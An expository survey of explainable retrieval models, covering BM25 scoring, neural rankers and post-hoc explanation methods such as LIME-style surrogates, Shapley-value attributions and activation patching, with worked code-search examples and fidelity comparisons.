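# Intrinsically explainable retrieval models

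## How retrieval models score documents, and what it means to explain a score

A retrieval model takes a query and a collection of documents and returns the documents in order of relevance. Web search engines use such models, as do patent and legal search, tools that find code for programmers, and chatbots that look up passages before they answer. The documents may be texts, images or pieces of code. The model computes a relevance score for each document, a single number for how well the document fits the query, and sorts the collection by that score.

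Until about the early 2010s, most systems built the score from properties a person could name, such as how often a word occurs in a text. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) describe in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* how newer systems convert text early on into long lists of numbers whose entries have no obvious meaning. These systems usually find better results, but it is much harder to work out why a given result came first. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable Information Retrieval* that a neural ranking model can learn shortcuts, which produce the right answer for the wrong reason. They add that people who search professionally, for instance in law or medicine, need to know where a result came from.

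Suppose a programmer searches for Python code to "merge two dictionaries in place and overwrite existing keys". A Python dictionary is a table of keys and values. If the first dictionary lists the colour as red, and the second lists the colour as blue and the size as 3, the merge should leave the first with colour blue and size 3. Candidate A adds the size but leaves the colour red, because it skips any key that is already there. Candidate B also changes the colour, so it is the right answer. The pair comes from a user study in *XSearch* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that matches each requirement in a query to lines of code.

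### Four ways to compute the score

The best-known formula from before neural networks is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s for Okapi, a search system at City University in London. It adds up one contribution for each query term that occurs in the document:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

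Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times term $t$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The first factor, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. With $N$ documents in the collection and $n(t)$ of them containing the term,

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}$$

The constant $k_1$ controls how much a word's repetition affects the score. At 0, only the word's presence matters, and at very large values the formula approaches a raw count. The constant $b$ controls how much the formula penalizes long documents, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give typical values of 1.2 to 2.0 for $k_1$ and 0.5 to 0.8 for $b$. In this version of the IDF, a word that occurs in more than half the documents gets a negative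 weight. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* suggests a floor of zero for these weights.

This example uses an invented collection of 1,000 code snippets with their comments, and only three words of the programmer's query. Candidates A and B are both of average length, and neither contains any query word more than once. The long fraction therefore equals 1 for every query word present, and each word contributes its IDF (with natural logarithms). A's comment contains the phrase "does not overwrite existing keys". B overwrites existing keys but does not contain the word "overwrite".

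| Query term | Snippets containing it | IDF | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merge | 9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| dictionaries | 49 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| overwrite | 4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Relevance score | | | 13.0 | 7.6 |

BM25 ranks the wrong candidate first, and the table fully explains why. A gets 5.4 points for a word in a comment about what A fails to do. Repetition would have a limited effect. With $k_1$ at 1.2, a second "merge" in B would raise that word's contribution by 37.5%, and no number of repeats could raise it above 2.2 times the IDF. Although BM25 doesn't account for meaning, *Latent Terms* (2026) calls it "surprisingly competitive" with neural methods, especially when its constants are tuned to the data.

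A single-vector retriever can get past the mismatch of words. A neural network turns the query into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and a network turns each document into another list of the same length. Training pushes the embeddings of matching pairs together, so "overwrite existing keys" can end up close to code that assigns new values to old keys, whatever words the code contains. The score is the dot product of the two lists,

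$$s(q,d)=\sum_i q_i\,d_i$$

or else the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Since the document's embedding does not depend on the query, a system can compute the embeddings for the entire collection in advance and only has to embed the query when somebody searches. The price is that all contact between query and document happens in that one sum. *MixLM* (2025) notes that such limited interaction can miss fine-grained meaning.

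A cross-encoder takes the query and the document as one input. Each query word can then affect how the network processes each document word, and vice versa, and a final layer turns the result into a score. This suits a query with several conditions. But nothing about the pair can be computed before the query arrives, so the network must run once for every candidate document, as *Domain-Adaptive and Scalable Dense Retrieval for Content-Based Recommendation* (2026) explains. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) cites measurements in which rankers of this type, built on the language model BERT, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as earlier models.

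Large search systems therefore tend to work in two stages. BM25 or a single-vector retriever picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from the collection, and a cross-encoder reorders only those. Whether the second stage helps depends on the queries. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) combined four first-stage retrievers with cross-encoders and with large language models as rerankers. Reranking improved results on queries that require reasoning, but on ordinary semantic search the strongest embedding model did best without reranking.

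Khattab and Zaharia introduced late interaction, which falls between the two neural designs. The model keeps a separate embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word), finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up those similarities.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a single-vector retriever scores candidate A at 0.83 and candidate B at 0.86. The order is right this time, but the programmer can't tell from 0.83 that A merges the dictionaries correctly and fails on the overwriting. The 0.03 gap might come from the overwriting, or equally from a variable name or the length of a comment.

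A lower score for A would not help either. Suppose candidate C overwrites existing keys but returns a new dictionary, so it fails on "in place". C could also score 0.83. Two candidates with different faults would then have the same score, and no interpretation of it could distinguish them, because the sum doesn't preserve which requirement failed. Liu and colleagues report that developers are ordinarily in this position, with a similarity score but no indication of which part of the code satisfies which part of the query.

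Cross-encoders have the same limitation. A cross-encoder may well process the overwriting condition correctly when computing its score, but it still outputs only one number.

### Two sources of explanations, and two ways to judge them

Researchers have tried to explain scores in two ways. One is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure runs after the model has scored or ranked the documents and leaves the model unchanged. The procedure might delete words from candidate A and record how the score changes, which is roughly the idea behind LIME and the Shapley-value methods. It usually produces a feature attribution, a number for each input feature that represents its contribution to the output.

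A built-in explanation is a step in computing the score. BM25's table of contributions is one, because the score can't be computed without it. Saha and colleagues report that researchers generally regard BM25 as inherently explainable, but note that it is debatable which models belong in that class. The label needs more care with neural models. Anand and colleagues found that most retrieval models described as interpretable by design are only partly so. Some combine partial scores in a readable way but compute those partial scores with an opaque network. Others select a few sentences as the basis for the score, then score them with an opaque model.

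An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing or it matches what human annotators would have marked. It can be plausible without being faithful. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) gives the example of a network that detects cancer from an artefact in the scan, while a post-hoc method highlights a believable patch of tissue. A doctor who sees that patch will trust the prediction because of tissue that played no part in it.

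In the code search example, suppose a retriever ranks B first because its function is named merge_dicts, but an explanation tool highlights the line that overwrites the keys. The highlight is plausible but unfaithful, and the programmer would discover the problem only when the same retriever recommended a badly behaved function with a good name. BM25's explanation of candidate A is completely faithful but implausible, since nobody would accept "it contains the word overwrite" as a reason to prefer code that does not overwrite. The explanation is useful because its implausibility exposes the mistake. Comparing an explanation with human labels therefore cannot by itself establish whether it is faithful, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision should disagree with the labels.

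Both surveys distinguish pointwise explanations, which account for one document's score, from pairwise ones, which account for the model's preference between two documents, and listwise ones, which are meant to cover a whole ranking. These can differ even in the simplest model. In the table above, "merge" supplies 4.6 of A's 13.0 points, about a third, so a pointwise explanation of A's score has to include it. But B gets the same 4.6 points from "merge", so the pairwise explanation of A's lead over B consists only of "overwrite". A list of ten documents contains 45 such pairs, and a short listwise explanation has to account for as many of them as possible.

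### Aligned explanations

Lobet and Chiaromonte want more than an explanation that comes from inside the model. Their standard, which they call explanatory alignment, has three conditions. The attributions must be intrinsic, meaning that the model itself produces them. They must construct the prediction directly, through a simple operation. And they must apply to features that a person can interpret. An explanation is aligned when the model's output can take the form

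$$y=g(\pi(x),z)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\pi(x)$ the attributions that the model computes from it, $z$ the interpretable features, and $g$ a simple function such as a weighted sum. The function $\pi$ may be as complicated as one likes. What has to be simple is the last step, from attributions and features to the output.

BM25 fits this form. The features are the query terms, with their damped counts as values, the attributions are the IDF weights, and $g$ multiplies and adds. The single-vector retriever's score is also a plain sum, so a list of every product $q_i d_i$ would be intrinsic and would add up exactly to the score. The list fails only the third condition, because nobody can name what coordinate 212 of an embedding represents. Attributions from gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) fail an earlier condition, because they come from the model's own internals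 but the model never uses them to make the prediction. A standard cross-encoder does not produce attributions.

Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude from this last point that any post-hoc explanation is "necessarily a rationalization". They argue that most networks contain no attributions for a post-hoc method to recover. This seems right as a point about the definition, but it goes too far as a judgment of post-hoc methods. A method that correctly predicts how the ranking changes when someone deletes a word has captured something true about the model, whether or not the model stores that fact anywhere. Experiments are needed to show how often post-hoc methods do this.

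An aligned explanation is also not necessarily a sensible one. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained image classifiers to detect triangles, and each classifier computed its output from a map of weights over the pixels. In one version, the part that produced the weights was too simple to capture spatial patterns. That version still classified accurately, but its maps located the triangles at close to chance level. The maps would have been useless to anyone looking at them, even though the classifier did use them to calculate its output.

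They use "alignment" to mean a link between an explanation and a prediction. In retrieval research, the word more often means matching parts of the query to parts of the document, such as matching "overwrite existing keys" to the line of code that does it. From here on, "alignment" has this second meaning unless noted otherwise.

### Measuring a ranking, and measuring an explanation of it

Two numbers recur in the experiments. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, measures how good a ranking is when one correct result is enough. For each query, take 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, then average over the queries:

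$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of queries. If the first correct result is in first place for one query, second for another and fourth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Changes near the top of the ranking affect the measure most. A drop from first place to second lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a drop from tenth to twentieth lowers it by 0.05.

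Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and researchers use it mostly to test explanations. They rebuild a ranking from the explanation alone and measure its agreement with the model's own ranking, which is called the explanation's fidelity. Tau is the number of document pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from -1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orders. If the model ranks four documents A, B, C, D and the explanation yields B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 - 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

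Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.67 therefore means that 83% of pairs agree, not 67%, and a tau of 0 means that half of them do, which is what random shuffling would give on average. Tau also counts every pair equally, although the programmer in this example only needed to understand the order of A and B, the one pair that the explanation gets wrong.

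## How explanations are produced after the ranking

Most post-hoc methods only need to run the trained model on altered documents. The resulting explanation may be a list of weighted words, a simpler ranker or a location inside the network.

### Deleting words and fitting a linear model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016 and explains the decisions of classifiers. It makes many altered copies of one input, collects the classifier's output for each copy, and trains a simple model, called the surrogate, on the results. The surrogate only has to be accurate for inputs close to the original.

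The method doesn't carry over directly to search because a ranker, unlike a spam filter, returns a score instead of a label, and a score of 7.3 doesn't mean "relevant" by itself. *EXS* (Singh and Anand, 2018) gets the label from the other documents in the ranking. To explain why a document is in the top ten, EXS makes 2,000 copies of it with random words removed, and the ranker scores each copy. EXS labels a copy "relevant" if it still scores above the tenth document and "irrelevant" otherwise. It then fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the words left in the copy, and shows the user the words with the largest coefficients in a bar chart. For the query "rail strikes" on a news collection, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour of one top result, and the name "jimmy" counted against it.

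To explain why document A ranks above document B, EXS uses B's score as the threshold instead of the tenth document's. In the same news search, EXS attributed the order of two results to the words "railway" and "union". EXS can also add up each word's coefficients across all the top results to show roughly how the ranker interpreted the query.

The yes-or-no label throws away a lot of information. If a document scores far above the tenth, almost every copy stays in the top ten, and the classifier has little to learn from. Singh and Anand therefore offer two graded labels. One depends on the copy's rank and equals $1-\text{rank}/k$ within the top $k$. The other compares the score of the copy $d'$ with that of the top document $d_1$:

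$$P(\text{relevant})=1-\frac{R(q,d_1)-R(q,d')}{R(q,d_1)}=\frac{R(q,d')}{R(q,d_1)}$$

Copies that score at least as high as $d_1$ get a probability of 1. The formula only makes sense for positive scores, but some neural rankers produce negative ones. If the top document scores -2, a copy that scores -4 gets a "probability" of 2. Anand and colleagues note that a related method, LIRME, fits the surrogate directly to the scores.

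Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Rank-LIME*, explain a whole list at once. In early experiments they could not reliably reconstruct a list's order from explanations of its separate documents. Their method, RankLIME, takes a query, a list of documents (ten in their experiments) and a sample of the training data. It changes how often words occur in the documents and has the model rank each altered list. The surrogate has one weight per word, shared by all documents in the list, and ranks the documents by the weighted sum of their word counts. RankLIME looks for weights that reproduce the model's rankings of the altered lists, and returns the weights of the most important words.

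An altered list $z$ counts for less the further it is from the original $x$:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distance $\Delta$ is the sum of the cosine distances that the query and each document have moved, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

Explaining a list rather than a single document required two further changes. Random edits produce texts that no one would write, such as a page that mentions "San" many times but never "Francisco", and the model's behaviour on such a page reveals little about its behaviour on real ones. RankLIME therefore estimates from 1,000 training documents which word counts tend to rise and fall together, and edits the documents accordingly. It also needs a different loss function, because LIME minimizes the squared difference between two numbers, whereas RankLIME compares two orders. Kendall's tau changes only when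 two documents swap places, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four smooth substitutes and got the best results with ApproxNDCG and with edits to groups of words rather than single words, although the group edits raised the generation time from 340 to 500 seconds in their set-up.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on settings that somebody has to choose, such as $\sigma$. Shapley methods start from a rule for dividing credit, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for players who win something together. For a ranker, the players are the features, such as a document's length or its word overlap with the query. A coalition $S$ is any set of features, and $v(S)$ is the value that the model achieves with only those features. Out of $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

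$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The difference in brackets is what $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ features join in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average of what $i$ adds, taken over every possible order of joining.

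Two things are still missing. Most models can't run with a feature absent, and the formula needs $v$ to be a single number, whereas a ranker outputs a list. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, deal with the absent features by masking. They overwrite each feature outside the coalition with its value from some other example, and average the results over many such background examples. The same overwritten value goes into every document in the list, so a masked feature can no longer distinguish one document from another. To get a single number, they compare the new ranking with the original one:

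$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\tau(\pi,\pi_{S,b})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the original ranking, $\pi_{S,b}$ is the ranking after masking with background example $b$, and $\tau$ is Kendall's tau. A feature gets a high value if the model needs it to reproduce the original ranking.

If the list contains only candidates A and B from the BM25 example, RankingSHAP, like a pairwise explanation, gives "merge" a value of zero because hiding the word in both candidates never changes which comes first. Heuss and colleagues also allow other choices of $v$, such as tau for the top $k$ only, or the distance that one document moves.

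The exact calculation is rarely practical. One of the two datasets that Heuss and colleagues used has 46 features per document, which gives about 70 trillion coalitions. They therefore use KernelSHAP, an approximation that samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting values. They list the computation it still requires as one of the method's limitations.

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025), in *RankSHAP*, use the same formula but a different $v$, the normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. This is a standard measure of how good a ranking is when documents have relevance grades:

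$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{IDCG}}$$

$\text{rel}_i$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking has an NDCG of 1. With a single relevant document, NDCG is 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.5 if it comes third. Some versions replace $\text{rel}_i$ with $2^{\text{rel}_i}-1$, which makes no difference when all grades are 0 or 1.

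What the explanation means depends on where the grades come from. If human judges supply them, the Shapley values divide the credit for a good ranking. If they come from the model's own scores, as in one of the measures Chowdhury and colleagues used to evaluate RankLIME, the values divide the credit for the model's ranking, good or bad.

### A two-feature ranker by hand

Suppose a code search tool scores each candidate's relevance as $w+3h$, where $w$ measures the candidate's word overlap with the query and $h$ measures how well the code's behaviour fits the query. The three candidates are from the dictionary example, and their numbers are invented.

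| Candidate | $w$ | $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (doesn't overwrite) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B (correct) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| C (returns a new dictionary) | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The tool ranks the three candidates B, C, A. There are four coalitions of features. With no features, the candidates tie, so the table below gives the average over the six possible orders for that coalition. For NDCG, B has grade 1 and the others have grade 0.

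| Features in use | Order | Tau with original | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 0.71 |
| $w$ | A, B, C | -0.33 | 0.63 |
| $h$ | B, C, A | 1 | 1 |
| $w$ and $h$ | B, C, A | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders of joining, and each gets a weight of one half. With tau as the value,

$$\phi_w=\tfrac12\left(-\tfrac13-0\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-\tfrac16,\qquad \phi_h=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac76$$

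The same steps with NDCG give -0.04 for $w$ and 0.33 for $h$. Word overlap has a negative value both times, even though it raises the score, because on its own it would put A first. The tau values add up to 1 and the NDCG values to 0.29. Each sum is the difference in that metric between using both features and using none.

### The dispute over axioms

Researchers often favour Shapley values because they follow from a few requirements, or axioms. Heuss and colleagues list four: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ (efficiency), two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value (symmetry), a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero (dummy), and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate values (additivity). Only Shapley's formula satisfies all four. Heuss and colleagues argue that RankingSHAP "directly inherits" this property because it applies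 SHAP, the standard Shapley method for single predictions, to the tau of a ranking. In *RankSHAP*, however, Chowdhury and colleagues propose their own axioms, rank-efficiency, rank-missingness, rank-symmetry and rank-monotonicity, and list RankingSHAP among the methods that violate them.

The conflict comes from the choice of $v$, which must be specified before any of these axioms can be applied, rather than from the axioms' different names. Missingness corresponds to the dummy axiom, and Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a monotonicity condition can replace additivity. The first version of *RankSHAP* (2024) based its axioms on NDCG, and RankingSHAP fails them. In the example above, its values add up to 1, where NDCG-efficiency requires 0.29. It would also fail missingness if a third feature sometimes swapped A and C but never moved B, because tau would give that feature credit even though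 it can't affect the NDCG. If the axioms are based on tau instead, RankSHAP's values fail them, since they add up to 0.29 instead of 1.

In the later slides *Interpreting Ranking Models*, Chowdhury presents a more general theorem that, for every metric in a class of effectiveness metrics, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the axioms. If agreement with the original order counts as such a metric, the theorem supports RankingSHAP.

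The slides also attribute a particular loss function to RankingSHAP, which the method is supposed to minimize:

$$\sum_{z}\left[\tau\bigl(f(z),g(z)\bigr)\right]^2\pi_x(z)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's ranking of an altered input and $g(z)$ is the surrogate's. This does not match the algorithm that Heuss and colleagues describe. Their tau compares two rankings by the same model, before and after masking, and KernelSHAP then fits a linear function $g$ to the resulting numbers. The loss is therefore

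$$\sum_{z}\left[\tau\bigl(\pi,f(z)\bigr)-g(z)\right]^2\pi_x(z)$$

If $\tau$ in the slides' version is the usual correlation, that loss is smallest when the surrogate's order is unrelated to the model's, which can't be the intent.

The two papers apply the axioms to different value functions, and the criticism of RankingSHAP also rests on a different algorithm. Heuss and colleagues are right about their own method, at least for exact values, since sampling satisfies the axioms only approximately. The axioms don't determine whether tau or NDCG is better. Tau suits someone who wants to understand the entire list, and NDCG someone who mostly cares about the top.

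### Simple rankers that imitate complex ones

A surrogate can also be a working search engine. In *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, Singh and Anand (2018) look for a few extra query words that make a simple, readable ranker reproduce the order of a complex one. These words indicate how the complex ranker interpreted the query. For the query "afghanistan flag", a neural ranker trained on news articles yielded words such as "US", "official" and "november". Another, which used word embeddings from Wikipedia, yielded "symbol", "nation" and "flagpole".

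The method begins with about 1,000 candidate words that are frequent in the retrieved documents but not in general. For each word $t$ and each pair of documents in which the complex ranker puts $d_i$ above $d_j$, it computes

$$P_{t,(i,j)}=S_E(t,d_i)-S_E(t,d_j)$$

where $S_E$ is the simple ranker's score for that word. A set of words covers a pair if these differences add up to more than zero, which means that the simple ranker would order the pair correctly. The goal is to cover as many pairs as possible with at most ten words. A word that helps with one pair can hurt with another. In an example for the query "health hazards", "medicine" covered three pairs, and adding "handle" reduced the number to two. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm adds one word at a time and always picks the one that gains the most pairs.

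The choice of document pairs strongly affected the results. Singh and Anand tested the method on a ranker whose expansion words they knew. Using only the 45 pairs from the top ten documents, they reproduced the ranking almost perfectly, with a tau of 0.96, but only 13% of the chosen words were correct. When they added random pairs from further down the ranking, for 2,500 in total, 58% of the words were correct, but tau fell to 0.50. If the complex ranker's scores are available, the method can also test candidate words directly. It replaces each word with one outside the ranker's vocabulary, which keeps the document's length the same, and discards words whose removal hardly lowers the score.

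Intent words explain one query at a time. Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2024), in *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation*, built a surrogate that covers all queries. It consists of BM25 and a thesaurus, which lists pairs of a query word and a document word with a score between 0 and 1. "Car" and "vehicle", for instance, have a score of 0.68. If a document contains the query word, BM25 works as usual. If it doesn't, the best thesaurus score among the document's words replaces the word count:

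$$f(t,D)=\begin{cases}\text{count of }t\text{ in }D & \text{if }t\in D\\ \max_{u\in D}T(t,u) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the BM25 example, candidate B ranked below A because it lacked the word "overwrite". Suppose B contains "replace", and the thesaurus scores that pair 0.6. With $k_1$ at 1.2, B gains 5.4 × (0.6 × 2.2) / (0.6 + 1.2), or about 4.0 points, and rises from 7.6 to 11.6. It still ranks below A, which scores 13.0, because no thesaurus match can count for more than a single exact match.

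The scores come from a neural network called PaRM, which learns to imitate a cross-encoder. The cross-encoder can't score word pairs itself because it rates one-word documents as irrelevant. For example, the single word "Plato" doesn't answer the query "Who is Plato". In the first phase of training, PaRM splits the query in two, keeps the document words that the cross-encoder attended to for each half, and scores the halves separately. It is trained so that the difference between the summed scores of a relevant and an irrelevant document matches the cross-encoder's. In the second phase, PaRM supplies the missing word counts in BM25 and learns to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. Kim and colleagues then scored a billion word pairs and kept the 553,864 with scores above 0.1.

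The thesaurus is a list, so researchers can check it for oddities. For the query word "car", "Ford" has a score of 0.38 and "Honda" has 0.28. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a document of average length, a mention of Ford adds 53% as much to the document's score as an exact match, and a mention of Honda adds 42%. For "when", years around 2015 score much lower than earlier or later ones, possibly because the training data date from that period and the current year rarely answers a question about time. The thesaurus also lists "cud" as a match for "CUDA", Nvidia's computing platform, because an encoding error turned quotation marks in the training data into a stray letter.

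The second phase learns from relevance labels, not from the cross-encoder, so a score may partly reflect the dataset. Kim and colleagues addressed this with separate tests and found the same biases in several neural retrievers. The thesaurus also leaves most of the cross-encoder's ability unexplained. On 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions, it raised BM25's MRR from 0.160 to 0.180, while the cross-encoder reached 0.375. Anand and colleagues report a similar limit for an earlier global surrogate, which could not capture a complex model's behaviour everywhere, even with much more training data.

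### Changing the numbers inside the network

Activation patching intervenes in the network's internal calculations. Catherine Chen, Jack Merullo and Carsten Eickhoff adapted it to retrieval in 2024 to find where a neural retriever tracks how often a query word occurs. Van Marken and Petcu repeated the study in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025). Both teams used TAS-B, a single-vector retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head lets each token take in information from other tokens.

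The procedure requires three runs:

1. In the baseline run, the model scores a document with a neutral filler word, "a", added at the end.
2. In the perturbed run, it scores the same document with a query word added instead, and the researchers save the output of every component.
3. In the patched run, it scores the baseline document again, but the researchers replace the output of one component with the saved one.

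The result is the share of the score change that this one component restores:

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the extra query word raises the score from 0.80 to 0.84, and patching one head raises it to 0.82, that head accounts for half of the effect. This is evidence of cause because the researchers changed nothing else.

For documents near the top of the ranking, van Marken and Petcu traced most of the effect to three of the 72 heads: head 9 in layer 0, head 6 in layer 1 and head 3 in layer 2. The first two mainly connect the added word with other occurrences of the same word. The third directs attention to the CLS token, whose final embedding represents the document. Chen and colleagues had also identified a fourth head, in layer 3, but van Marken and Petcu no longer found it important after correcting an error in the original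 code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place. When they added the query word at the beginning of the document instead of the end, the same three heads had a negative effect, so these heads do not simply count words.

Patching also requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, in this case term frequency. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a few active features, can reveal properties that nobody was looking for. The study also used only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when a query word was added, so its test cases were not typical searches.

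Van Marken and Petcu then tested whether each further repetition of a word adds less to the score, as it does in BM25. Adding another copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases when one copy had already been added, and in 39% when ten had. They excluded these cases before looking for the heads responsible, so their finding that certain heads show diminishing returns applies only to cases where another copy raises the score. They also point out that a text ending in the same word ten times is unlike anything the model saw in training.

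## How faithful explanations made after the ranking are

A simple way to test an explanation is to rebuild the model's ranking from the explanation alone. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury and colleagues did this for BM25 and for three neural rankers built on the language models BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They sampled 250 queries from the test sets of MS MARCO and Robust04, a collection of about 528,000 news articles. The features were words, which they removed by deleting every occurrence from the query and the documents. Each explanation method could test up to 5,000 such alterations per decision. Chowdhury and colleagues then kept only the seven words with the largest weights, because people can't take in many more. They scored each document by adding up the weights of the listed words it contained, and compared the resulting order with the ranker's own.

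The table gives Kendall's tau for MS MARCO and, in brackets, the share of document pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half right.

| Method | BERT, top 10 | BERT, top 100 | BM25, top 10 | BM25, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.12 (56%) | -0.12 (44%) | 0.08 (54%) | -0.09 (45.5%) |
| EXS | 0.36 (68%) | 0.11 (55.5%) | 0.39 (69.5%) | 0.24 (62%) |
| RankLIME | 0.41 (70.5%) | 0.23 (61.5%) | 0.45 (72.5%) | 0.26 (63%) |
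| RankingSHAP | 0.45 (72.5%) | 0.28 (64%) | 0.52 (76%) | 0.31 (65.5%) |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 (79.5%) | 0.39 (69.5%) | 0.63 (81.5%) | 0.47 (73.5%) |

RankSHAP gets about four in five pairs right for BERT's top ten and seven in ten for its top hundred, where EXS does little better than chance. The Llama 2 ranker was about as easy to explain as BERT, with RankSHAP scoring 0.60 for the top ten and 0.39 for the top hundred.

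Chowdhury and colleagues also computed a weighted tau, in which a pair counts for more the further apart its two documents are in the order rebuilt from the explanation. With this weighting, RankSHAP's result for BERT's top ten falls from 0.59 to 0.41, and the figure is lower for every other ranker too. The errors therefore fall disproportionately on documents that are far apart in the rebuilt order. One would expect the opposite, since a wide gap ought to mean a clear difference, but here it is no sign that the explanation has put the pair in the correct order.

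### Why the test does not recover BM25

BM25's score is a sum over query words, so a complete and exact explanation exists, and a good method should find it. Yet in the table's BM25 columns, RankSHAP gets 18.5% of the pairs in the top ten wrong. It does only slightly worse on BERT, so the complexity of neural networks can't be the main reason for the errors.

The limit of seven words is probably a minor cause here. Words outside the query affect a BM25 score only through the document's length. The programmer's query about dictionaries has nine words, and two of them are "in" and "and", so a correct list of seven would leave out almost nothing important. Robust04's queries, which describe what the user wants, tend to be longer, but RankSHAP's figures for BM25 are nearly the same there, 0.61 and 0.45. The limit may well matter more for neural rankers, which respond to many words outside the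 query.

Ignoring word counts does more damage. In the earlier BM25 example, the IDF was 5.4 for "overwrite", 4.6 for "merge" and 3.0 for "dictionaries". Suppose a snippet of average length contains "overwrite" and "dictionaries" once each, so it scores 8.4. Another snippet of the same length contains "merge" three times and "dictionaries" once. With $k_1$ at 1.2, it scores 4.6 × 1.57 + 3.0, or 10.2, and ranks higher. An explanation with one weight per word gives the second snippet only 7.6, even if the weights are the exact IDFs, which reverses the order. Such an explanation also gives the same score to any two documents that contain the same query words, regardless of word counts and document lengths.

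Ties alone could account for all of the loss in the top ten. If an explanation breaks ties at random and orders all other pairs correctly, tau averages 1 minus the share of tied pairs, so a tau of 0.63 would mean that 37% of pairs are tied. That is plausible at the top of a BM25 ranking, where most documents contain most of the query terms.

Ties probably don't explain the low fidelity for the top hundred documents. Documents further down are more likely to lack a query word, so ties should be rarer and fidelity higher, but tau drops to 0.47. The value function is a likelier cause. RankSHAP divides the NDCG among the words, and the NDCG changes by 0.37 when a single relevant document moves from first place to second, but by less than 0.02 when it moves from 50th to 80th. Words that affect only the order of the lower part of the list therefore get almost no credit. The sample budget may also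 have contributed, since it stayed at 5,000 even though a longer list contains more distinct words.

Chowdhury and colleagues report no runs with a longer word list or with counts as features, so this split between causes is an inference. It affects how to read the other scores, because BERT's 0.59 is well below a perfect 1 but close to the 0.63 that the same procedure achieves on a fully transparent ranker.

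### Explanations that depend on the reference

Another way to find problems is to compare explanations with each other. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, examined a method that approximates Shapley values from inside the network. DeepSHAP compares the network's activations for a document with its activations for a reference input. For images, the usual reference is a black picture. Text has no obvious equivalent, so they tried five:

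- a document made of unknown-word tokens
- very common words, which carry little information
- words untypical of the top thousand results
- a random document from outside the top thousand
- a random document from the bottom of the top thousand

They explained the top three results for each of 50 difficult Robust04 queries, using three neural rankers. In most cases, the word lists from two different references overlapped by less than 50%. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists, so two ten-word lists with five words in common overlap by 33%.

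For the query "cult lifestyles", one result was an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. "Cult" came first in all five lists. With unknown words as the reference, the next words were "followers", "black" and "fraternities". With a document from the bottom of the results, they were "numbers", "english" and "college", and this list shared no word except "cult" with any of the others.

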